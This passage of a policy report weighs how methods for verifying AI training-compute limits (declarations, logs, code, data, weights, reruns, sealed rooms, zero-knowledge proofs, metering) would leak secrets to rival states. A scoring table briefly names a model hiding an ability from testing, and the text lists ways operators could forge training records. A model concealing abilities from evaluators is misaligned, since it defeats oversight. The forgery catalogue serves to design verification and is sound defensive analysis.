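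| Estimate | What it measures | Yearly reduction in compute | Value of a 3.2-fold edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach | Training a small model on fixed data | 1.6 times | 30 months |
| *The Price of Progress* | Running open models | 3 times | 13 months |
| Ho and colleagues | Training the most capable models | 6 times (1 to 50) | 8 months |
| Epoch AI | Ho's later best guess, with all phases of training | 10 times (2 to 50) | 6 months |
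| MIRI | Catching up with an earlier model | 20 times (2 to 200) | 5 months |

Past rates may also be a poor guide to progress under a compute limit. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the measured gains between 2017 and 2023 to two changes whose benefits grow with the size of the training run: the switch to the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, and a better balance between weights and data. Epoch AI reports that, in the paper's experiments, the transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as its predecessor at 10¹⁵ operations and 26 times at 3 × 10¹⁶. The conclusion for large models needs some caution because it extrapolates from these small experiments across five orders of magnitude. If it holds, part of the yearly progress came from larger runs. A limit would stop runs from growing, so the laboratory's 3.2-fold edge could be worth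 more than 13 months.

### Other explanations for the gap

A ratio of 3.2 is small compared with some of the effects that could distort it, most clearly that of reinforcement learning. Until about September 2024, most developers spent around 100 times as much compute on pre-training, the initial phase of predicting text, as on all later training. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) reports that new methods for training models to reason then let developers cut pre-training compute roughly tenfold without losing performance. Comparing models from before and after that change would show a large edge even if the developer had only adopted a method that is now widely known.

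Distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one, can have a similar effect. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the original model's capabilities with about 3% of its training compute. The savings are less certain for today's models, but Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) suggests that distillation may cut the compute needed severalfold across a broad range of tasks.

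Suppose the laboratory had trained a larger model with 10²⁷ operations before the agreement, then used it to write training data for the new one. If the declaration included the older run, the total would be 1.3 × 10²⁷ and the edge would disappear. The European guidelines count the generation of synthetic data towards training compute, according to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*. It is less clear whether a developer should also count the training of the model that wrote the data. Both sides of an agreement would need the same definition, or their ratios would mean little.

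Compute spent at answer time affects observed capability. With the same training compute, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored about 50 on a widely used index when it reasoned before answering and 41 when it did not. A rival comparing two models therefore has to give both the same allowance for reasoning, or it will mistake the effect of longer reasoning for better training.

Benchmarks can also mislead because developers may tune their models for them. When DeepSeek distilled R1 into smaller models, the apparent saving in pre-training compute was several-fold on a set of hard science questions and several orders of magnitude on a mathematics test. Even without such tuning, results depend on the choice of index. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 166 to Claude Fable 5.1's 164 on Epoch AI's general index but 164 to its 167 on software engineering, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*.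 A state could reduce both problems by writing its own private tests.

A declaration of the final training run would also leave out experiments, which use most of a developer's compute. GPT-5's final run probably used less compute than GPT-4.5's, but Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. The laboratory with the 3.1 × 10²⁶ run might therefore have used more compute overall than the rival that needed 10²⁷. The rival may also have had a bad run, so a careful analyst would compare the declaration with figures from several developers.

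Any one of these could account for a ratio of 3. A ratio of 30 between two models of the same generation, tested privately and with equal time to reason, would be much harder to dismiss. Disclosing an exact total is therefore most dangerous for a developer with an unusually large lead.

### What a rival could do with the ratio

A rival could not tell from the ratio which technique to try, because a 3.2-fold edge could come from cleaner data, a new architecture or a better way to set the training speed. A series of compute totals would help somewhat more. If two successive models took the same compute and the second was far more capable, the improvement must have come between them, and the rival could look at what the laboratory published or whom it hired in those months.

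Still, knowing that an improvement exists can change what a rival works on. Epoch AI calls this the "four minute mile" effect, after the barrier that other runners soon broke once one had shown it was possible. Several developers produced reasoning models within months of OpenAI's o1, the first reasoning model. One of them, DeepSeek-R1, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, compared with a speculative estimate of 4 × 10²⁵ for o1. In biology, a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release and with little public information.

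OpenAI may have changed course after seeing a rival's efficiency. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* quotes Josh You, an Epoch AI analyst, who believes the company saw it as "a big disaster" that GPT-4.5 was worse at coding than a smaller Anthropic model. OpenAI's next flagship used less pre-training. He is interpreting events from outside, but if he is right, OpenAI learned enough from Anthropic's released model to react without any declaration from Anthropic.

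The declared total helps other developers distinguish better ideas from greater spending. A developer that sees a superior model can respond by buying more chips or by searching for a better method, and the ratio of capability to compute helps it choose. As with the abandoned technique in the scoring section, one small fact could redirect a year of work. The choice matters less under a compute limit, because no developer can legally exceed the limit by buying more chips, and all of them will be searching for efficiency anyway. The ratio would then mainly show how much more efficient training could become.

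Finding what works still takes time and compute. Epoch AI doubts that copying alone could make up for a tenfold disadvantage in compute, and notes that the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI spend much more on experiments than on final runs. If they could simply copy what works, they should need far fewer experiments.

### Exact figures, bands and yes/no answers

Inspectors checking a limit of 5 × 10²⁶ only need to know whether a training run is above or below it. A less exact figure would be enough for that, and it would leave the rival less certain how large the edge is.

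| Form of the answer | Edge over a rival that needed 10²⁷ | Value at 3 times a year |
|---|---|---|
| Exact total, 3.1 × 10²⁶ | 3.2 times | 13 months |
| Total within 30% | 2.5 to 4.6 times | 10 to 17 months |
| Band from 10²⁶ to 5 × 10²⁶ | 2 to 10 times | 8 to 25 months |
| Yes/no: below 5 × 10²⁶ | At least 2 times | At least 8 months |

A 30% margin protects very little, since the confounders already create more uncertainty than that. It also weakens the check, because a run declared at 4 × 10²⁶ could have used 5.2 × 10²⁶. The band works better. Its upper edge is the limit, so it shows whether the run complied, and it hides whether the laboratory has a modest lead or a very large one.

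Even a yes/no answer about compliance reveals some information. If a model matches the capability of one that took 10²⁷ operations to train and still complied, its developer must be at least twice as efficient. The only way to prevent this leak is to withhold the answer. The leak is smaller for low thresholds, because many models exceed them and learning that one more does reveals almost nothing. The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* cites a count of at least 201 models above 10²³ operations, the European Union's indicative threshold for general-purpose AI.

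The inspected party must also be able to prove the coarse answer without revealing the exact total. The compute accounting that Scher and Thiergart describe could allow this, because it only has to rule out a breach.

One good argument for collecting exact figures is that negotiators could hardly decide how far to lower a compute limit without better data. As algorithms improve, a developer can reach a dangerous capability with less compute, so *The Closing Window* argues that the limit would have to come down. A limit of 5 × 10²⁶ would have to fall to about 1.7 × 10²⁶ after a year if the compute needed falls threefold, but to 8 × 10²⁴ if it falls 60-fold. An international body could collect exact totals in confidence and publish only the average rate of improvement, although both sides would have to trust it with the individual figures.

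### What rivals already know

In 2020 OpenAI described the architecture, training recipe and data of GPT-3 in detail, and in 2022 Google published how capability changes with compute, data and model size. Developers now disclose very little of this kind of information, according to Noahpinion. Epoch AI's comparison of American and Chinese models leaves the training compute entry for OpenAI's GPT-5.2 blank. Where laws require developers to report that a model has passed a compute threshold, they usually report it to a regulator.

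The Noahpinion article argues that rivals already understand the industry-level figures. Published estimates vary widely, but this does not refute the argument, because AI companies have internal data that outside researchers lack. The article makes an exception for recent breakthroughs that foreign companies do not know about. One laboratory's exact training compute total for a named model could reveal that such a breakthrough exists, so the argument supports publishing averages and perhaps bands, but not individual totals.

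A well-informed rival might estimate the total fairly closely without a declaration. If it knew that the example cluster's 100,000 chips had worked on one model for 90 days, and guessed a utilisation between 30% and 50%, it would estimate 2.3 to 3.9 × 10²⁶ operations. Usually it would not know how long the run lasted or which model it produced. The declaration links the total to a model, but negotiators could weaken that link by having developers report runs under code numbers instead of model names. This would work better for a developer with many large runs than for one that trains a single flagship model a year, since the flagship's release date would reveal which run produced it.

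### Scores

These scores are for a released model. They assume that the rival state receives the answer and already knows the chip count, but not the length of the run.

| Form of the declaration | Hardware efficiency | Algorithmic efficiency | Architecture and recipe | Data mixture | How an operator could defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact total, with weights and tokens | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | Understate the weights, tokens or passes |
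| Exact total, with chip-hours and utilisation | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | Understate the utilisation or the hours |
| Exact total alone | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | Leave out part of the training |
| Band from 10²⁶ to 5 × 10²⁶ | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | The same |
| Yes/no answer at the limit | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | The same |

The other three secrets score 0. If an international body held the exact total and passed on less, algorithmic efficiency would score 1/2 if it passed on only the band and 0/2 if it passed on only the yes/no answer. The band would score 0 for a rival that had already placed the run within it.

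Before a model's release, disclosing its exact training compute total scores 0 for exposing algorithmic efficiency, because a rival cannot yet test the model, and 1 for exposing capability, because the rival can roughly predict it from the total. The efficiency score rises to 2 on release day, even if the developer tells the inspectors nothing more, because the rival can then compare the total with the model's observed capability. The developer cannot take back the total by then, although the efficiency advantage it reveals will shrink as rivals improve.

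## Training logs, code, data and model weights

A declared total of 3.1 × 10²⁶ operations is unverified until somebody checks it against the training run. The most direct evidence is the laboratory's training log, code, data and finished weights. These can show things that meters and chip readings cannot, but they contain nearly everything a developer wants to keep from a rival.

### Training logs

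A training log records every step of a run. In each step, the program processes one batch of text and then adjusts the weights. Suppose the example cluster's model uses a trillion weights per token and trained on 52 trillion tokens, in batches of 52 million. The log would have a million entries, one about every 7.8 seconds, and inspectors could rebuild the total:

6 × 10¹² weights × (5.2 × 10⁷) tokens × 10⁶ steps ≈ 3.1 × 10²⁶

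The log can also show whether the run started from scratch. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, warns that an operator could report one long run as several shorter ones, each starting where the last one ended. Two runs of 3.1 × 10²⁶ operations would each be within the limit, but the model they produced would have taken 6.2 × 10²⁶. This would show in the loss at the start of the second run, which measures how badly the model predicts the next token. With a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens, a model with random weights starts with a loss of about 12 (the natural logarithm of 200,000), while a model that has already been trained starts far lower.

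The rest of the loss curve shows how much the model improved with additional compute, which a rival can compare with its own runs. The log also contains the batch sizes and the learning-rate schedule, which sets how far each step moves the weights. Restarts show when hardware failed, and when engineers went back to an earlier copy of the model and changed a setting because the loss had jumped. A rival could learn from these entries which fixes work in a very large run, where experiments are most expensive.

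A laboratory cannot undo the disclosure of the settings in its training log. But the settings suit one model on one cluster, so a rival would have to adapt them, and they lose value as designs change. The log is also weak evidence by itself, because an operator can invent large numbers of plausible entries.

### Code

The code is the best evidence of whether a developer has followed rules about how it trains a model. If a rule limits compute, inspectors can use the code to find how many operations each token takes, instead of relying on the rule of thumb. The code also shows whether the program trains a model at all. Baker and colleagues describe a program that appears to train a model but copies in finished weights that the operator has hidden in the data.

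They suggest preventing this by requiring code with a fixed structure. One part makes the prediction and measures the error, another works out the corrections, and a third adjusts the weights. The third part could be limited to fewer than 10,000 characters, and inspectors could swap the second for their own version to see whether the results agree. Inspectors could then concentrate on the first part, but it contains the architecture, which the developer would want to keep secret.

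A reviewer who reads all the code also sees the methods that keep 100,000 chips busy and usually the list of data sources. This exposure cannot be undone, because a reviewer who understands an idea can describe it to colleagues in a few sentences.

### Training data

Inspecting the training data can help show that a model was not trained on prohibited material, such as code for cyberattacks (Shavit's example). It can also confirm the amount of data behind a declared total.

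Random sampling protects a list of chips quite well, because inspectors see only a few hundred serial numbers, but it protects a data mixture much less. Inspectors could use 1,000 random documents to estimate the share of any kind of text to within about 3 percentage points. They might also work out what the developer's filters remove from what is missing in the sample. The same sample would be almost useless for finding rare material. If one document in a million broke the rule, the chance of finding any would be about 0.1%.

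Software would have to search the whole dataset. Baker and colleagues suggest comparing how often each token appears with what is normal for that kind of text, or using a trusted model to look for suspicious documents. The operator could also trace documents to public collections or to the companies that supplied them, but this would expose its licensing deals.

If its data mixture is disclosed, a developer can change the mixture for its next model, though a rival could keep using the old one. Disclosure is permanent for people whose private messages or medical records are in the data.

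### Weights

Access to the weights lets inspectors confirm which model a developer is using and test it for abilities the developer has missed or concealed. A rule that only limits compute does not require such tests, so inspectors would use the weights mainly to check the training record.

Anyone who copies the weights can use the model freely, retrain it to remove its safeguards or use it to generate training data for another model. The weights also reveal the size of each layer, and therefore much of the architecture, but not how the model was trained. Shavit points out that people can copy weights undetectably and run them on consumer chips, so a leak can't be reversed.

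### Is it worse to lose the code or the weights?

The answer depends on how soon the rival needs the benefit. The rival in the previous section needs 10²⁷ operations to match the laboratory's model with its own methods, which is more than the limit allows. If it copied the weights, it would have an equal model the same day.

If the rival got the code instead, and the code explained the whole 3.2-fold edge, it would need 90 days on an equal cluster to catch up. It could then continue training to the limit of 5 × 10²⁶, and after about 145 days it would have a better model than the one it could have copied. The code would also improve its later runs. In practice the rival would take longer, because part of the edge probably comes from the data and the rival's engineers would need time to adapt the code. Still, losing the code looks worse than losing the weights in an agreement meant to last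 for years, though the reverse looks true in a crisis.

Code is also harder than model weights to protect from a human inspector, who can leave with its main ideas in memory. A trillion weights take up 2 terabytes at two bytes each, so nobody can memorise them, and guards can check people for storage devices as they leave.

### Rerunning parts of the training

Shavit proposed a way to test a training record without showing it to inspectors. It builds on proof-of-learning, a method Jia and colleagues devised to show who trained a model.

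1. At random moments during training, built-in software briefly freezes a chip and copies the share of the weights in its memory. It stores a commitment to that copy.
2. The operator keeps a transcript of the run, made up of the settings, the data in order and regular copies of all the weights, called checkpoints. Inspectors receive only commitments to the transcript.
3. Inspectors examine a random sample of chips and collect the stored commitments.
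4. They pick random pairs of neighbouring checkpoints. A cluster that both sides trust, with no outside connection, starts from the first checkpoint and repeats the training up to the second.
5. The cluster reports whether the results match the record and whether the run kept the rule.

Shavit estimates that inspectors would need to examine about 60 of an operator's 100,000 chips each year to have a 90% chance of catching a training run that reached twice 1.27 × 10²⁶ operations. This assumes that each chip saves a copy every ten days on average.

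Repeating the whole run would cost as much as the original. It would not give exactly the same weights either, because tiny hardware differences build up. Over a short segment the differences stay small, so the cluster accepts the segment if

‖W′ − W‖ < ε

W is the recorded checkpoint, W′ is the result of the rerun, and ε is the largest difference that hardware noise could explain.

Shorter segments take less computation to check but need more storage. With a checkpoint every 1,000 steps, the example run would have 1,000 segments, and a trusted cluster of 1,000 H100s at 40% utilisation would need nine days to rerun each one. As with missing chips, inspectors would need to sample about 300 segments to be 95% sure of catching at least one falsified segment if 1% were falsified. Rerunning that many would take more than seven years. With a checkpoint every ten steps, rerunning 300 segments would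 take only 27 days, but the operator would have to store 100,000 checkpoints, and Shavit expects that each may take terabytes.

### Forged records

A matching rerun shows that the recorded steps lead to the recorded weights, but not that the operator actually took those steps. Baker and colleagues call the first property faithfulness and the second uniqueness, and uniqueness is the unsolved part. The operator knows the true history of its run and may be willing to use more compute on a forgery than on the training.

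One way to cheat is to join records of different runs together. If a record of 1,000 segments has a single false join, inspectors who check ten segments at random have a 1% chance of finding it. They need tests that take little enough compute to apply to every segment, alongside compute-heavy reruns of a few. Baker and colleagues collect tests for this and other ways to cheat, several of them from experiments by Choi and colleagues.

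| What the operator might do | Possible test | What remains unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| Choose starting weights or a data order that leads to a desired result | Require both to be verifiably random | In some reinforcement learning, the model generates its own data as it learns |
| Join records of different runs | Look for sudden jumps in the weights | Normal patterns of change are imprecise |
| Add or leave out data | Check whether each checkpoint remembers the data it saw last | Researchers have run few experiments |
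| Copy in finished weights | Fix the structure of the code | The prediction code still needs close examination |
| Claim needless calculations that the chips never performed | Search the code for work that affects nothing | This may be the hardest way of inflating a total to detect |

Invented work matters most for compute accounting, because an operator could use it to explain chip-hours spent on a secret run. Someone may also find a forgery that passes every test on the list. Inspectors have one advantage, according to Shavit, because the operator must commit to its record before it knows how they will test it.

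Rerunning a job protects secrets only if it happens somewhere secure. In *OVIG* (2026), a committee reruns random parts of a job, but the model's owner first publishes the starting model, the data and the training procedure. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) keeps a company's model private by having the company's client rerun the work inside a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a processor.

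Rival states would have more reason to doubt the processor. Baker and colleagues cite Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in Intel and AMD protections of this kind. Scher and Thiergart call computing infrastructure that both sides trust "a tall order".

### The MIRI design

*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026), a working paper for MIRI, describes a design in which each side brings its own computers and checks the other's output. The design is meant to avoid the need for a chip that both sides trust. Nuclear arms-control researchers have tried for three decades to build such electronics and have succeeded only with extremely simple devices.

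The process starts with network taps, which copy all the traffic between a group of AI servers and the outside world. The splitters that divide the light in the cables are simple pieces of glass, so both sides can inspect the splitters for hidden electronics. Each tap turns the traffic into hashes, the short fingerprints used in commitments, without interpreting it. Only the hashes leave the site. The operator recomputes them to check that the tap has added nothing, and its own equipment converts and re-sends the signal to remove anything hidden in the light or the timing. The operator also keeps the original traffic and a list of what it claims each part contains.

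Later, the inspecting party picks hashes at random and sends its choice through a one-way link to a sealed room on the operator's site. The operator must supply the matching traffic and anything else needed to rerun the computation. The room has at least three sets of computers, one trusted by each side and one by a third party. Each set checks the traffic against the hashes, reruns the computation and tests whether it was allowed.

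The room releases an answer only if the computers agree, and disagreement leads to an investigation. If everything is in order, the room might release only the list of hashes it checked. If not, it could identify the suspicious hashes. Missing traffic counts as a failed check, but a rerun that does not match leads to an investigation because the cause could be a fault.

Fast AI chips are too complex to secure fully, so each side controls its own chips through a much simpler device. This device gives the chips the inputs but not the result that the operator claims, so a compromised chip cannot just repeat that result.

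### What could still leak

The inspecting party's computers handle weights and customers' messages inside the room, and Cankaya warns that a leak of even a few bits could matter. One of those computers could send a signal by deliberately giving a wrong result to block an answer. Cankaya counts each such fault as one bit and proposes a limit on how many faults both sides will tolerate.

The computer could send more information by choosing which answer to block. If one fault is permitted among 1,000 answers, the computer can block none of them or any one of them. Those 1,001 possible outcomes can carry up to about 10 bits, which could reveal whether the laboratory uses a particular technique but is far too little to copy a model.

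Exact reruns are possible only if the operator gives the room the chip type, exact weights, software versions, batch sizes and details of how it divides work among chips. This information stays inside if the seal holds. But the inspecting party may also want public labels on the hashes to help it choose what to check. Labels such as "answer to a user" or "file download" would show when customers were active. Even without labels, the number of hashes might indicate how much traffic the site handles.

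The stored traffic is also a risk because it may contain customers' messages that the operator would otherwise have deleted, and a thief could steal them without breaking into the sealed room.

### Proofs without a sealed room

Cankaya's fallback is the zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method of showing that a calculation is correct without revealing its private inputs. According to *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026), the operator rewrites the calculation as algebraic conditions, then proves that it knows values that satisfy all of them. The inspector's computers never handle the weights or data.

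Most such systems for AI still make the architecture public, because it determines the conditions. This could be worse than a sealed rerun for a developer with an unusual design. Cankaya mentions a method that hides the architecture and reveals only the model's approximate size, but it works on convolutional networks, which are used mainly for images.

*IMMACULATE* (2026) says zero-knowledge proofs need much more computation than trusted execution environments, which run at close to normal speed. In a test that Cankaya cites, one Nvidia A100 took 803 seconds to prove one pass of a 13-billion-weight model over 2,048 tokens. Proving time grew roughly with the square root of the model's size. If that trend continued, 1,000 such chips would take about two days to prove only the prediction part of one training step at the example cluster.

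The method is more practical for checking a finished model, where each proof can cover one request. Cankaya calculates that 100 chips could produce about 11,000 proofs a day for the 13-billion-weight model. If all of them passed, inspectors could be 95% confident that less than 0.028% of requests broke the rules.

### What exists so far

Network taps between a data centre and the outside world would cost less than 0.01% of the site's price, according to Cankaya's *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*. They suit a site that serves customers, because prompts and answers pass through them. Most of a training run's traffic stays inside the cluster, so these taps might capture little more than data going in and a model coming out. Taps inside the cluster would capture more, but at 100 gigabytes a second, each would fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds. The design is therefore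 less ready for the example cluster than for a site that only runs finished models.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes how the taps could work, but Cankaya says the arrangement still needs engineering tests and deliberate attempts to break it. A treaty would probably require a device that uses fixed circuits to strip hidden signals from network traffic, and nobody has built one. The closest working version is a reprogrammed network switch. Cankaya has reproduced the exact arithmetic of a 4-billion-weight model, but only with slow, experimental software. It is also unclear how to power the sealed room without creating a leak, or how to tell a fault from cheating.

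An alternative is to attach a guard processor to each AI chip inside a tamper-proof case. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes a version that records training activity and wipes its secrets if someone opens the case. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could design and test one form of guard processor in under two years and then fit it to existing chips.

Two companies are running pilots, according to Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*. Amodo, a hardware engineering firm, is building a system that combines network taps with reruns on one rack of Nvidia H200s. Its rerun method, DiFR, checks a finished model's answers while allowing for small numerical differences, so a successful pilot would not show that the method works for training. The pilot is also much smaller than the example cluster, which would fill about 2,500 racks.

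The startup Lucid Computing has fitted monitoring equipment to racks of H100 servers in a research cluster. A government-funded team controls the test plan, tries to defeat the equipment and publishes the results, including failures. This should give more convincing evidence than a demonstration by the developer alone, though Amodo's article includes no results from either pilot.

### Scores

How these measures rank depends on whether people or a sealed process reads the material. If people read it, code exposes the most secrets in full, while copied weights expose the model itself. If a sealed process reads it and releases only a yes/no answer, logs, code, data and weights can all score 0 for exposure, provided the process works as designed. The choice between them then depends on how much would leak if the seal failed.

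These scores assume that the model is unreleased and that the recipient is the rival state.

| Form of the measure | Hardware efficiency | Algorithmic efficiency | Architecture and recipe | Data mixture | Capability and weights | How the check could fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspectors read the log | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 | The operator invents entries |
| Inspectors read the code | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 0 | The operator ran different code |
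| Inspectors read random data samples | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 | The sample misses rare material |
| Inspectors copy the data | 0 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 0 | The operator withholds some data |
| Inspectors copy the weights | 0 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 4 | The operator supplies another model |
| Sealed room tests the weights, releases scores | 0 | 0/1 | 0/3 | 0/1 | 2/4 | The model hides an ability |
| Sealed room reruns training, releases yes/no | 0/4 | 0/4 | 0/4 | 0/4 | 0/4 | A forged record passes |
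| Zero-knowledge proof with public architecture | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 | The proofs cover too little of the work |

The training log's score of 3 for algorithmic efficiency is borderline for a single run but clearly justified for logs from several runs, because a rival could see which changes helped. Every item in this section scores 0 for site and capacity if the rival already knows the chip count.

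Customer data scores 0 for the example cluster unless the training data include users' conversations. If they do, reading samples or copying the data would score 4, and a sealed rerun would score 0/4. A sealed room that checks a service's traffic would also score 0/4.

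## What harmless-looking data reveal when combined

The scores so far mostly cover each measure by itself, but a real agreement would use several at once. Baker and colleagues identify more than 20 verification mechanisms and arrange them in their six layers, with one mechanism in each layer for every part of the task. Inspectors could then compare readings from the same site with each other and with public information. Combining items that are each harmless alone can reveal a secret, which is called the mosaic effect.

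Just Security calls the idea that harmless-looking data can reveal sensitive information when combined a fundamental principle of intelligence gathering. In American law, the government has used this idea mostly to classify documents and to refuse requests under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets people ask for official records. An agency argues that a harmless-looking record could reveal something sensitive to a foreign analyst who already has related information. The main legal account is a 2005 article by David Pozen in the *Yale Law Journal*.

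Pozen argued that the mosaic theory is by its nature especially prone to abuse, according to WNYC Studios' *Sum of its parts*. Almost any record might matter to someone who has the right other records, and a judge who cannot see those other records has little way to test a claim that it does. Charles Davis, a researcher on official secrecy, told Defense Media Network that the theory is ambiguous enough for the government to justify withholding too much material. In *The Mosaic Theory*, Jaffer (2010) accepts that small facts can become significant when combined, but notes that officials usually offer the theory as an argument rather than a description.

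A state that wanted to obstruct inspectors could invoke the mosaic effect against every meter and form, arguing that each would expose secrets when combined with other data. One safeguard is to ask the state to write out each step of that inference, with numbers and a margin of error. If the final estimate is too imprecise to use, the mosaic effect is a poor reason to refuse the measure.

### From a chip count to a quantity of training data

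Suppose a rival state has the example cluster's official chip count and minute-by-minute electricity load. The laboratory has released a model that anyone can pay to use.

The load rises to about 126 megawatts and stays there for 90 days, apart from short drops. The rival concludes that one large job ran during that period. Its estimated dates could be wrong by several days, since a site meter barely distinguishes training from other heavy work and engineers may test the cluster first. An error of 10% seems reasonable to assume. Monthly totals would make the dates much less certain.

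The load and the chip count also check each other. Epoch AI's *Estimation* calculates a cluster's peak power demand as

power = rated power per chip × number of chips × overhead for other hardware × power usage effectiveness

For H100s rated at 700 watts, with Epoch AI's overhead of 1.82 and a power usage effectiveness of 1.2, the example cluster's peak demand would be 153 megawatts. If the state had declared only 70,000 chips, the calculated peak would be at most 107 megawatts. A load of 126 megawatts would then give inspectors a reason to look for undeclared hardware, so combining these data can help inspectors as well as spies.

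For the next step, the rival needs a figure for utilisation. Epoch AI's *Estimation* warns that assumptions about it may make estimates of training compute less accurate. Published figures vary a lot:

- AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* assumes 40%.
- *Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports 56% for training on 128 H100s.
- *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports 21% when training ran steadily and 18% once the slow periods after restarts counted too.

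The two low figures come from Nvidia's B300, which has more than twice the H100's peak speed, so they may not apply to this cluster. If the rival assumes 40% and allows for an error of a factor of 1.4 either way, its range is 29% to 56%. The rival's best estimate of training compute is then 3.1 × 10²⁶ operations, which is what the laboratory would have declared.

The price and speed of the released model give a rough idea of its size, because a model that uses more weights for each token costs more to run and is usually slower. In *Frontier language models have become much smaller*, Erdil (2024) used price and speed to estimate the size of OpenAI's GPT-4o. OpenAI served it at 100 to 150 tokens a second for $10 per million tokens, while the older GPT-4 Turbo reached at most about 55 tokens a second and cost $30. Erdil compared such figures with a model of serving costs and estimated that GPT-4o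 had around 200 billion weights, but said the estimate could easily be off by a factor of two.

A model's price and speed also depend on things other than its size. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) reports that models using similar numbers of weights per token can have different list prices. Choosing among providers of one model, DeepSeek-V3.2, raised its average speed by about 90% over the developer's own service. A rival that estimated a model's size from one provider's price and speed could therefore be badly wrong.

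A model's answers to factual questions can also reveal its approximate size, since a model needs weights to store obscure facts. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) compared the scores of 93 open models on 1,400 factual questions with their known sizes, then used the relationship to estimate the sizes of closed models. The estimates may be off by a factor of about three in either direction. They also track a model's total weights more closely than its active weights, the ones it uses for each token, and the formula for training compute uses the number of active weights.

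Suppose price and speed suggest about one trillion active weights. The rule of thumb for training compute then gives the amount of training data:

tokens = (3.1 × 10²⁶) ÷ (6 × 10¹²) ≈ 52 trillion

| Link in the chain | Best estimate | Possible error, up or down |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 100,000 | None, if the official count is right |
| Length of the run | 90 days | 1.1 times |
| Utilisation | 40% | 1.4 times |
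| Training compute | 3.1 × 10²⁶ operations | 1.4 times |
| Active weights | 1 trillion | 2 times |
| Training tokens | 52 trillion | 2.2 times |

If every error pointed the same way, they would multiply to 1.1 × 1.4 × 2, or about 3.1, and the true number of tokens could be anywhere from 17 to 160 trillion. Independent errors partly cancel, and their combined factor is

exp √[(ln 1.1)² + (ln 1.4)² + (ln 2)²] ≈ 2.2

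That narrows the range to between 24 and 113 trillion tokens. The chain of inference fails completely if the example laboratory distilled its model from a larger one, as Erdil thinks developers probably did with GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The compute and price would then come from different models, and the estimate of 52 trillion would not apply to either.

Most of the uncertainty in the token estimate comes from the number of weights, which affects what the laboratory should protect. Declaring the exact training compute would reduce the error only from a factor of 2.2 to a factor of 2, while declaring the exact number of weights would reduce it to a factor of 1.4. A negotiator who looked at the two declarations separately would probably miss this difference.

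The estimate of compute is more useful to the rival than the estimate of data. It ranges from 2.2 to 4.4 × 10²⁶ operations, so a rival that needed 10²⁷ for an equal model would conclude that the laboratory's algorithms are between 2.3 and 4.6 times as efficient as its own. A declared total with a 30% margin gives almost the same range. The chip count and the site load each scored 0 for algorithmic efficiency because they were scored without linking the site to a released model. With that link, the pair scores 2, the same as an exact compute declaration. A laboratory therefore gains little by reporting only a broad band if it also accepts minute-by-minute metering.

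### When answers accumulate

Measures that release only a short summary can also expose sensitive information if they run for long enough. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, warns that a sequence of aggregate attestations may reveal the pace of a laboratory's experiments. An attestation is a signed statement about how chips were used, without the details of the work. His War on the Rocks article adds that patterns of outages may show how reliable a country's computing is. Analysts could also compare the attestations with satellite images, hiring, publications and supply-chain movements.

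Suppose a laboratory must attest each job above 10²⁴ operations, without saying what the job was for. In spring it attests a dozen jobs within a few weeks, then none for a month, then one that lasts all summer. A rival could reasonably guess from this pattern, though not from any single attestation, that the laboratory had tested several designs, chosen one and begun training its next flagship model.

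American judges have considered a similar problem in police surveillance. Just Security reports that opinions by Justices Alito and Sotomayor supported some version of a mosaic approach, which considers how long the monitoring lasted and how much information it gathered. A score for a monitoring measure should likewise specify how long the monitoring lasts.

Stored data are a further risk because a rival can reanalyse them with better tools. Daley argues that a state has to consider what an adversary may infer later as well as today. Li's knowledge test shows how much an estimate can change when only the analysis improves. His first version put OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 9.7 trillion weights. *Sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes* removed ambiguous and wrong questions, corrected how the program treated wrong answers, and lowered the estimate to about 1.5 trillion. The paper describes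 this figure as unreliable too, and Li agreed that giving any single estimate would not be honest. A state that keeps old readings can keep correcting its estimates in this way for years.

Daley expects better analysis to help inspectors both catch forbidden runs and infer things the inspected state wants to keep secret. He describes a loop in which the inspected state restricts its data because it fears what a rival might infer. The inspecting state is then less sure of compliance and asks for more access, which looks more dangerous as its tools improve. Better monitoring technology can therefore make agreement harder. The argument is plausible, but Daley supports it mainly with the history of arms control, and there is no AI agreement yet to test it on.

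### Filterability

Daley proposes filterability as the remedy. Inspectors should be able to separate the answer about compliance from everything else a monitoring channel carries, and the inspected party should be able to check what the channel collected, kept and disclosed. A promise by inspectors to ignore other information would not be enough. A technical body would state which adversary it assumes, test how much leaks when inspectors repeat questions or combine sources, limit how long anyone keeps the data, and give the inspected party records it can audit.

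A sealed box that reports only an alarm is partly filterable. But if the box reports every day and the inspectors also have the site load, the box alone cannot show that the whole arrangement is filterable. Daley cites work on minimal disclosure that measured and reduced leaks in six limited verification tasks, but says it does not establish that a whole regime facing a state is filterable. Whether monitoring of frontier computing can be filterable against a state is, he says, "conjecture". Rules for inspectors also cannot limit what a national intelligence service infers from other sources.

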